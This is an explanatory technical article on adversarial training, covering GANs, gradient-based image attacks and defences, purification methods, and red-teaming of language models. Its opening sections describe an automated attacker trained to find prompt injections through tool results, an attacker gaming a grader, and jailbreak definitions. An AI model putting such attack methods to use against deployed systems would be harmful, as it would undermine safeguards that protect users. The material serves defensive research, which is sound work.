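# Adversarial Training as a Defence Against Harmful Model Behaviour

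## The two-player training loop and the terms it uses

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs on which it fails. One process, the attacker, searches for these inputs. The model, called the defender, learns the right response to them, and the search begins again. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to text filters, reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), chat models, and agents (models that take actions such as reading e-mail or running code). Psychologists study a related idea in people, called inoculation, in which they show someone a weakened, refuted form of a misleading argument so that the full version persuades them less later.

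One reason to train a model against an opponent is that a developer can write a few thousand test questions but cannot check every input the model might receive. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that ordinary testing misses some failures for this reason. Collecting attacks by hand helps to a degree, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-made collections are small enough for a defender to overfit, so that it learns to resist the recorded attacks but remains vulnerable to new ones. Their paper, *GPT-Red*, describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. An attacker that keeps searching finds new failures where the current model is weak. Once the defender has learned to withstand an attack, repeating it earns the attacker no reward, so the attacker has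 to find another.

"Degenerate behaviour" is a loose name for what the attacker looks for. It covers harmful answers, such as help with building a weapon; broken text, such as a phrase that repeats without end; and outputs that exploit a scoring rule by earning a high score without doing what the score stands for. It also covers obedience to hostile instructions, usually through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to override those of its user or developer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak, by contrast, as an attack by the system's own user to get round restrictions on its output.

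Attackers can also exploit the scoring rules, winning in ways that teach the defender nothing useful. In one case from Wallace and colleagues, a model was instructed never to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader would count as a violation.

### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known two-player loop had a different purpose. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that could produce realistic data, such as images of handwritten digits. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator, $D$, receives a sample $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police,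 each side forcing the other to improve until the fakes pass for genuine. Both networks work on one quantity, $V$:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first average is over real samples and is high when $D$ scores them near 1. The second is over generated samples and is high when $D$ scores them near 0. In each round of training, the programmer draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$, then draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator to lower $V$.

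Suppose the generator stands still for a moment. What is the best the discriminator can do? At any point $x$, its score contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to $V$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of real and generated samples there. Setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

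If the real density at some point is 0.6 and the generated density is 0.2, the discriminator's best score there is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, meaning that three in four samples at that point are real. This interpretation holds only if the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated samples, an assumption Goodfellow (2017) makes explicit in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. With nine generated samples for every real one, the chance that a sample at that point is real drops to 0.25. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a discriminator as a filter, because harmful messages seldom make up half of actual traffic.

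A score of 0.75 also means that the generator makes too few samples of this sort, and its next adjustments will tend to move samples towards places where $D$ gives high scores. Training can settle only when the two densities match everywhere. Then $D^*(x)$ is one half for every $x$, and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the unique optimum by substituting $D^*$ into $V$, which gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. This optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

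Their proof that training reaches this equilibrium assumes that the discriminator finds its best response in every round and that the generator can represent any distribution. Real GANs adjust the parameters of finite networks, and Goodfellow says that the convergence results do not apply to them. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the crude fakes so confidently that the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. The common remedy is to have the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which makes the game no longer zero-sum (one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss). A generator may also come to produce only a few kinds of output that fool the discriminator, a failure known as mode collapse.

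### Training a model to withstand attack

Adversarial training as a defence has a min-max form of its own, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took from the older field of robust optimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$ to the input. The inner problem is to find the change that raises the loss most, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In each training step, the programmer attacks the current model on a batch of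 inputs, replaces the inputs with their attacked versions, keeps the correct answers, and updates the model as usual.

If the loss stays low at the worst point in $S$ for every input, no permitted attack can fool the model. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it doesn't cover attacks outside $S$. It also requires knowing the true maximum loss over $S$, and an attack algorithm finds only the worst input it reaches, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

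For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by a small fixed amount, and the slope of the loss guides the search. The formula is harder to apply to text because words are discrete, so there is no slope to follow from one sentence to the next, and nobody can write down the set of all prompts a determined person might try. Developers often use a second language model as the attacker and reward it for each success. The min-max formula still describes what they want, but the guarantee no longer holds.

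GANs and adversarial defences keep different players after training. In both formulas, the model worth keeping is the one under the outer "min". In a GAN built to produce realistic images, that model is the generator, and the discriminator is usually discarded because sampling doesn't need it. In a defence, it is the model that resists or judges attacks, and the generator of attacks is used to train it. Goodfellow remarks that a GAN's discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because it shows the generator how to improve. In a defence, the model under attack learns from the attacker.

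The desired end point differs too. A GAN has succeeded when its discriminator can do no better than chance, whereas a harm filter that gave every message a score of one half would be useless. A GAN's labels also come automatically, since the programmer knows which samples came from the data set, while deciding whether an answer is harmful or an attack legitimate requires judgement. Wallace and colleagues reward their attacker only for valid failures and use a mixture of programmed checks and language models to throw out the rest.

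### Where the opponent acts

The opponent can alter a model's inputs, as in the formula above. The altered input may be an image, a user's message, or a document that an agent opens during a task.

Adversarial training can also act on outputs. One model produces candidate answers and another, the discriminator, scores them, much as in a GAN. Of the possible arrangements, this is the closest to one. The discriminator learns to tell good answers from bad ones that resemble them. A producer trained on its scores will drift towards answers that the discriminator wrongly scores highly, and these can become new training examples for the discriminator.

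The last place to add the disturbance is inside the network. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, called its activations. Casper and colleagues write the network as two functions, $f$ for the early layers and $g$ for the rest. Ordinary adversarial training adds the disturbance to the input and computes $g(f(x + \delta))$, while latent adversarial training adds it to the activations from $f$ and computes $g(f(x) + \delta)$. The attack may only raise the loss, or it may push the network towards a chosen harmful behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes this second, targeted variant.

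Ordinary users cannot alter a model's activations, and Casper and colleagues say that an attacker who could is not the threat they have in mind. They hypothesise that a network's inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed form than raw inputs do, so disturbing those layers may cause a failure even when nobody has found an input that triggers it. However, some inner states correspond to no possible input, and training against them may waste effort on failures that could never occur.

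### Measuring an attack and a defence

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, know and try. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send queries and read the results.

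GPT-Red's threat model is a detailed example. The attacker may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own configuration. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It may query the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes sees the defender's full record of actions and the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text. Few outsiders would have those probabilities, so in this respect the defender faces a stronger attacker in training than in most real attacks.

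Attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. The choice between attempts and cases can change the figure greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published rates usually count the attacker's goals, and that many studies count a goal as met if one try out of many succeeds. An attack that works 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The paper takes the number 392 from a published comparison in which one method got 392 sampled responses per goal and its rival got one. Wallace and colleagues use both conventions in a single paper, counting a case as broken in one test if any attack on it succeeds and averaging over attempts in another.

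Someone, or something, must also decide whether each attack succeeded. This judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or a language model. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

$$(\text{true positive rate}) \times \alpha + (\text{false positive rate}) \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose 5% of attacks work, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes but wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate is 14%, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are actually failed attacks. As the defence improves, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded successes. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a judge may err more often on one model than on another. In their worked example, two systems with the same true success rate of 50% are measured at 46% and 60%, although the judge is right 80%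 of the time on both.

A fixed attack comes from a list written beforehand, while an adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defence it faces. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that an attacker who reads the replies and revises the attack can learn where a defence fails. The attacker does not need white-box access, since replies alone carry a good deal of information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, hold that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack cannot count as robust. A single adaptive success is therefore enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a failed attack does not prove the claim, because the attack may just have been a poor one.

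The distinction between adaptive and fixed attacks also applies to training. Inside the loop, the attacker adapts to the current defender, but attacks saved from an earlier round do not adapt to the next model. The asymmetry grows once the model is deployed. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that attackers keep learning about the defence, while the defence does not adapt to them.

A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. A defence therefore needs to be tested on ordinary requests as well as attacks, to measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For agents, the equivalent check is whether they still complete their work, so Wallace and colleagues reward their defender for finishing its original task as well as for resisting the attack. Bad test sets can hide over-refusal by counting it as safe behaviour.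 Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published collection of supposedly harmful prompts included a request to explain how subscriptions to adult websites work, so a model would have scored as safe for declining to answer it.

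## Training image classifiers on worst-case inputs, and cleaning inputs with a generator

Image classifiers are among the simplest models to train adversarially. An attacker can slightly change each number that makes up a picture, and the picture usually still clearly shows the same thing, so the correct answer doesn't change. The two main defences are to train the classifier on attacked pictures, and to leave it unchanged but first pass each picture through a generative model meant to remove the attack.

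### One step along the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change too small to notice can fool a network. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". Each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture scores 0.3. An attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift reduces the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 100 together reduce it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the classifier no longer reports a cat.

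Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out. With the same 100 inputs, they would typically move the score by about 0.05, a tenth as much. The attacker's advantage also grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. For $n$ inputs, shifts of size $\epsilon$ and weights of average size $m$, coordinated shifts change the score by $\epsilon m n$, whereas the effect of random shifts grows only with the square root of $n$.

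A neural network is not linear, but close to a given picture its loss may be nearly so. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the correct label $y$, and backpropagates to get the gradient. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each gradient component and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass, which is little enough computation to repeat at every training step.

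Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel shifts of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training the same kind of network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean digits and freshly attacked ones reduced that error rate to 17.9%. With random noise of the same size in training, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from the direction of the shifts. However, the test was easy because it used the same one-step attack as the training.

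The linear explanation has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the explanation implies. If the loss curves along the FGSM direction, a single large step can miss the worst-case input.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with several short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues used it to solve the inner problem of their min-max formula, the search for the most damaging permitted change:

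$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves any input outside the permitted limits to the nearest permitted value. The main test was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change it by at most 8, a limit usually written as 8/255. A value that starts at 100 must therefore stay between 92 and 108, and if a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. For each batch of training pictures, the attack started at a random point inside these limits and took seven steps of size 2.

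The worst-case picture changes when the network changes, so updating the network on attacked pictures might not lower its worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions, because the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

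They also checked whether PGD searches well enough by running it from 100,000 random starting points on individual pictures. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under attack) varied with the attack, from 56.1% against FGSM to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, even though they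 could learn the task from clean ones.

### Overfitting to the attack

PGD training is slow. With the ten-step attack that is now common, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training on one-step attacks would avoid most of this extra computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM perturbations had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of attacked images that a network can learn to handle only those.

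Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 by starting the step from a random point within the limits. They called its typical failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy climbs for much of training, then suddenly drops to around zero, while accuracy on clean pictures stays high. A developer who tracks only clean accuracy, or only accuracy against FGSM, will not notice the drop.

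*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a large network on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 2/255, the network trained with plain FGSM kept 74.7% accuracy under strong attack. With a limit of 12/255, it scored 80.2% on clean pictures but 0.0% under attack. Training with the random start at the larger limit also gave 0.0% under attack. A version that adds more noise before the step kept 30.2% accuracy under attack, and the paper's own method, which changes the shape of the step and needs no noise, kept 32.1%.

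The same collapse occurs when the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), one-step training left a network with 0.0% accuracy when 20 pixels could change, and smoothing the loss raised this to 63.0%. As a simpler precaution, Wong, Rice and Kolter ran PGD on a small batch now and then during training, stopping if accuracy suddenly fell. Their fast-trained model has held up reasonably well. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten models from a public leaderboard, lists its accuracy under attack as 43.2% with a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

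Robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020, develops more slowly and also affects PGD training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test pictures peaked partway through training and then declined, while accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising. The network was learning to withstand attacks on the particular pictures it trained on. They kept the version of the network that was most accurate on attacked pictures held back from training, and this alone matched most of the gains that other researchers had reported for newer training methods. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar in 2014. Their network's error on clean validation digits had levelled off while its error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the latter to decide when to stop training.

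More data also helps, because a network memorises less when its training pictures rarely repeat. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used generative models to make 300 million distinct pictures, and trained their best model on a mix of seven synthetic pictures to each real one.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than normally trained ones. In 2019 Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that for some data no training method can avoid this. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 100 weak features, each equal to 0.25 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is of little use alone, but their average has the same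 sign as the label 99.4% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on them.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.5. For a picture labelled +1, the attacker can move the average of the weak features from 0.25 to −0.25, which is their average in unaltered pictures of the other class. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on them falls from 99.4% to 0.6%. The strong feature only shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data would not help, because the weak features do carry information about the label, but the attacker can forge it. Experiments are needed to show how closely real photographs resemble this example.

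TRADES, a training loss that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in the same year, lets the developer choose a point on this trade-off. It starts from the fact that a model fails under attack for one of two reasons. Either it was wrong about the clean picture, or it was right but the picture lay so close to the boundary between classes that the attack could push it across. The loss has a term for each:

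$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the model's answer under attack, whether or not the answer was correct. Raising $\beta$ makes the model's answers more stable under attack but lowers its accuracy on clean pictures.

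Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with $\beta = 5$, and their best model correctly classified 93.68% of CIFAR-10 pictures when they were clean and 73.71% under attack. It therefore misclassified 6.3% of pictures without an attack, and the attack caused it to misclassify another 20.0%.

As of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 is 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The top model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. The model scores 93.6% on clean images, about 18 points higher than under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month before *VanillaBench*, ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first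 instead, but the two models differ by less than two points. RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024.

The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and the leading robust model makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on them. Part of this gap comes from architecture rather than adversarial training, since the best ordinary classifiers use different architectures. When Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6. Across the whole study, about half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. The gap is wider on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best ordinary model scores 96.1% on clean pictures, while the most robust model scores 75.1% on clean pictures and 44.8% under attack.

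Developers can recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One such combination has the smallest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, with clean accuracy within 4.3 points of the best ordinary classifier's.

To estimate how far more computing power could close the remaining gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimated would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

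They then looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best model, and found that many of them fooled people too. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the pictures, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. If people would have classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%, close to where the curves level off. Three people are a small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. Still, the result casts doubt on the method's assumption that a change within the limits never alters the right answer.

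### Perturbations that training left out

A classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel has not been trained on large changes to a few. The min-max guarantee doesn't cover those changes because they lie outside $S$. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that can alter 20 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels by any amount. Against the strongest attacks, one network trained on small changes to every pixel kept only 7.4% accuracy, while a different network trained on sparse changes kept 31.9%.

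The obvious remedy is to enlarge $S$ and train on several kinds of change at once, but Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that earlier defences designed for unforeseen attacks suffered a significant drop in performance. At a minimum, developers can test on kinds of change they did not train on. *Auto-ART* does this with three measures of the size of a change and finds worst-case failures that a single measure misses.

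### Gradient masking and the case for adaptive attacks

FGSM and PGD both depend on a useful gradient, so a defence can seem strong merely because it spoils the gradient, even though an attacker can still find images that fool the model by searching in another way. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

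They found three causes and devised a countermeasure for each. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, such as compressing the picture as a JPEG file. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The approximation can simply return its input unchanged, since a cleaned picture closely resembles the original. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences make random changes to each picture, which makes any one gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded its pictures at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. In the last group, the computation is so long that the gradient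 shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to shorten the gradient's path.

Gradient masking shows in a paper's own results. An attack of many steps should never do worse than an attack of one step, and an attacker who knows the model should never do worse than one who does not. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. If the results break any of these rules, the attack is too weak and the measured robustness is too high. One of the defences combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge, yet pictures made to fool a different model reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues used a better attack to reduce it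 to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and its accuracy held at 47%.

Training cannot fix masking, because the problem is in the test. Athalye and colleagues recommend an adaptive attack that researchers design only after the defence is complete. They also advise counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the images, but on different halves. The average accuracy is 50%, yet an attacker who tries both will always succeed. A slow attack should not count in a defence's favour either, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

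AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench figures, has since standardised part of this work by combining four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes two of them as versions of PGD, and attributes the set's popularity to its fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run to completion. Another of the attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. But a fixed set of attacks cannot account for every defence, so RobustBench excludes certain types of model and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness.

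*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows that the lesson still holds, in tests of defences for agents that work from images of web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, an agent protected by JPEG compression had 40.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker knew about the compression and used BPDA to attack through it. Adding random noise to the pages worked little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%.

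### Defense-GAN

A GAN can be used directly to defend a classifier. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes putting the classifier in the discriminator's place and training it against a generator of adversarial examples. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) took an approach less like adversarial training. They trained a GAN on clean pictures only, discarded the discriminator, and used the generator to clean each picture before classification. The procedure doesn't depend on a particular attack, so in principle it avoids the problem of perturbations that were left out of training.

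A generator that has learned to draw handwritten digits can produce a wide range of digits but, with luck, not the peculiar speckle that an attacker adds. For each incoming picture $x$, Defense-GAN therefore looks for the random numbers $z$ from which the generator makes the closest match:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. There is no formula for $z^*$, so the program runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random points and keeps the best result. With too many steps, the generator begins to reproduce part of the attack as well as the digit.

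Defense-GAN did very well in its original tests on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers against three attacks, including FGSM, designed with full knowledge of the model. Accuracy fell to between 1.7% and 33.1% without a defence, but stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN. Adversarial training did much worse, but it was at a disadvantage because they had trained those classifiers on FGSM alone. Defense-GAN's results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where even attacks built on a substitute model, without access to the real one, cut accuracy to between 37% and 59%. The perturbations in that test were large enough to make some of the pictures hard for a person to recognise.

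Samangouei and colleagues saw an advantage in forcing an attacker to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of the search. Athalye and colleagues suspected masking. They pointed out that the original results showed one of the signs of a failing attack, because an attack with no limit on the size of the change had fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time.

Their first test concerned the idea behind the defence. Defense-GAN assumes that the pictures a generator can make are safe to classify. They searched among exactly those pictures for one that was close to a given digit but that the classifier got wrong, by minimising

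$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier errs and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient has to pass through the generator only once, so nothing masks it. The search succeeded every time, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN always found the closest match, it would pass these pictures on unaltered and its accuracy would be zero.

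In practice the attack failed because the search for $z^*$ is imperfect and lands on a slightly different picture, which disrupts the attacker's changes. Athalye and colleagues then built a second attack with BPDA, treating the search as if it did nothing, and reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. That figure is only an upper limit on Defense-GAN's robustness. The remaining protection comes from a flaw in the search, so improving the search could weaken the defence. MNIST is also the easiest of the usual test sets, and Samangouei and colleagues had not shown that the method worked on CIFAR-10. PixelDefend, a similar defence that uses a different type of generative model, was claimed to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers, but Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 46% to 9%.

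### Purification with diffusion models

Cleaning pictures with a generative model, or adversarial purification, came back when better generators arrived. Nie and colleagues blamed the poor record of earlier purifiers partly on the generators themselves, for example on mode collapse in GANs, which leaves a generator unable to reproduce many legitimate pictures. They turned to diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise a little at a time. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the incoming picture $x_a$:

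$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the chosen noise level $t^*$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the result goes to an ordinary classifier. The added noise should mask the attacker's small, precise changes, and the diffusion model then regenerates the fine detail using what it learned from clean images.

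The noise must be strong enough to wash out the attack but weak enough to preserve the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures grow more alike as noise increases, which supports using noise to wash out the attack. They also proved a limit on how far the purified picture can be from the clean original, but that limit includes the full size of the attacker's change, so it does not show that purification removes the attack. The case for DiffPure therefore rested on experiments, in which it beat the best adversarial training of the time by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

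DiffPure is random, and it runs a large network many times in succession, so computing exact gradients takes a great deal of memory. These features had all misled testers before, and *DiffAttack* (2023) gives them as the reasons automatic attack suites had failed against diffusion purifiers. BPDA is also of little use here, because it works best when the defence barely alters a picture, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion models make substantial changes even to clean pictures. To save memory, Nie and colleagues had computed the gradient by solving a second equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which compared different ways of attacking these defences, objected that this method is only as accurate as the numerical solver it uses.

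Later tests found DiffPure much less robust than first reported. Its original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29%, and the attack from the 2023 re-evaluation reduced it to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% after computing the full gradient, averaging it over many random draws and running the attack for more steps. That test used 512 images, so its margin of error is about four points either way, much less than the 25-point drop. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise concludes from this work that the original gains were overestimated. The 45.83% figure is about the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, and far below the 74% to 75% of the best adversarially trained classifiers.

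Researchers continue to propose new diffusion purifiers, and testing them still takes a lot of computation. For this reason, *NADD* (2026) reports its results against adaptive attacks on 512 pictures. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a deliberately weakened purifier, with only nine denoising steps, took two days on two high-end graphics processors. It started from 64 correctly classified pictures, and by the strictest count only 14.1% survived 100 rounds. This count is hard to compare with others because a random purifier sometimes causes a mistake on a picture that the classifier would usually get right, and the score falls as the purifier gets more chances to do so. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives a way to compute exact gradients within a realistic amount of memory, so memory limits are less of a reason to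 run weak tests.

Purification is still practical because a developer can add it to an existing classifier without retraining. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in a picture and found that they seldom restored the clean original. More often, they smoothed the attacker's changes into a consistent direction, which weakened the attack without undoing it.

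## Filters for harmful text trained against people and generators

The defender in this section is a filter, a classifier that runs alongside a chat model or a discussion forum. It reads a prompt, an answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the text. Developers collect the harmful texts that scored too low, label them correctly and retrain the filter on them, without changing the chat model. An attack on text, unlike a small change to a picture, may well alter the correct label, because changing one word can turn an insult into a harmless remark.

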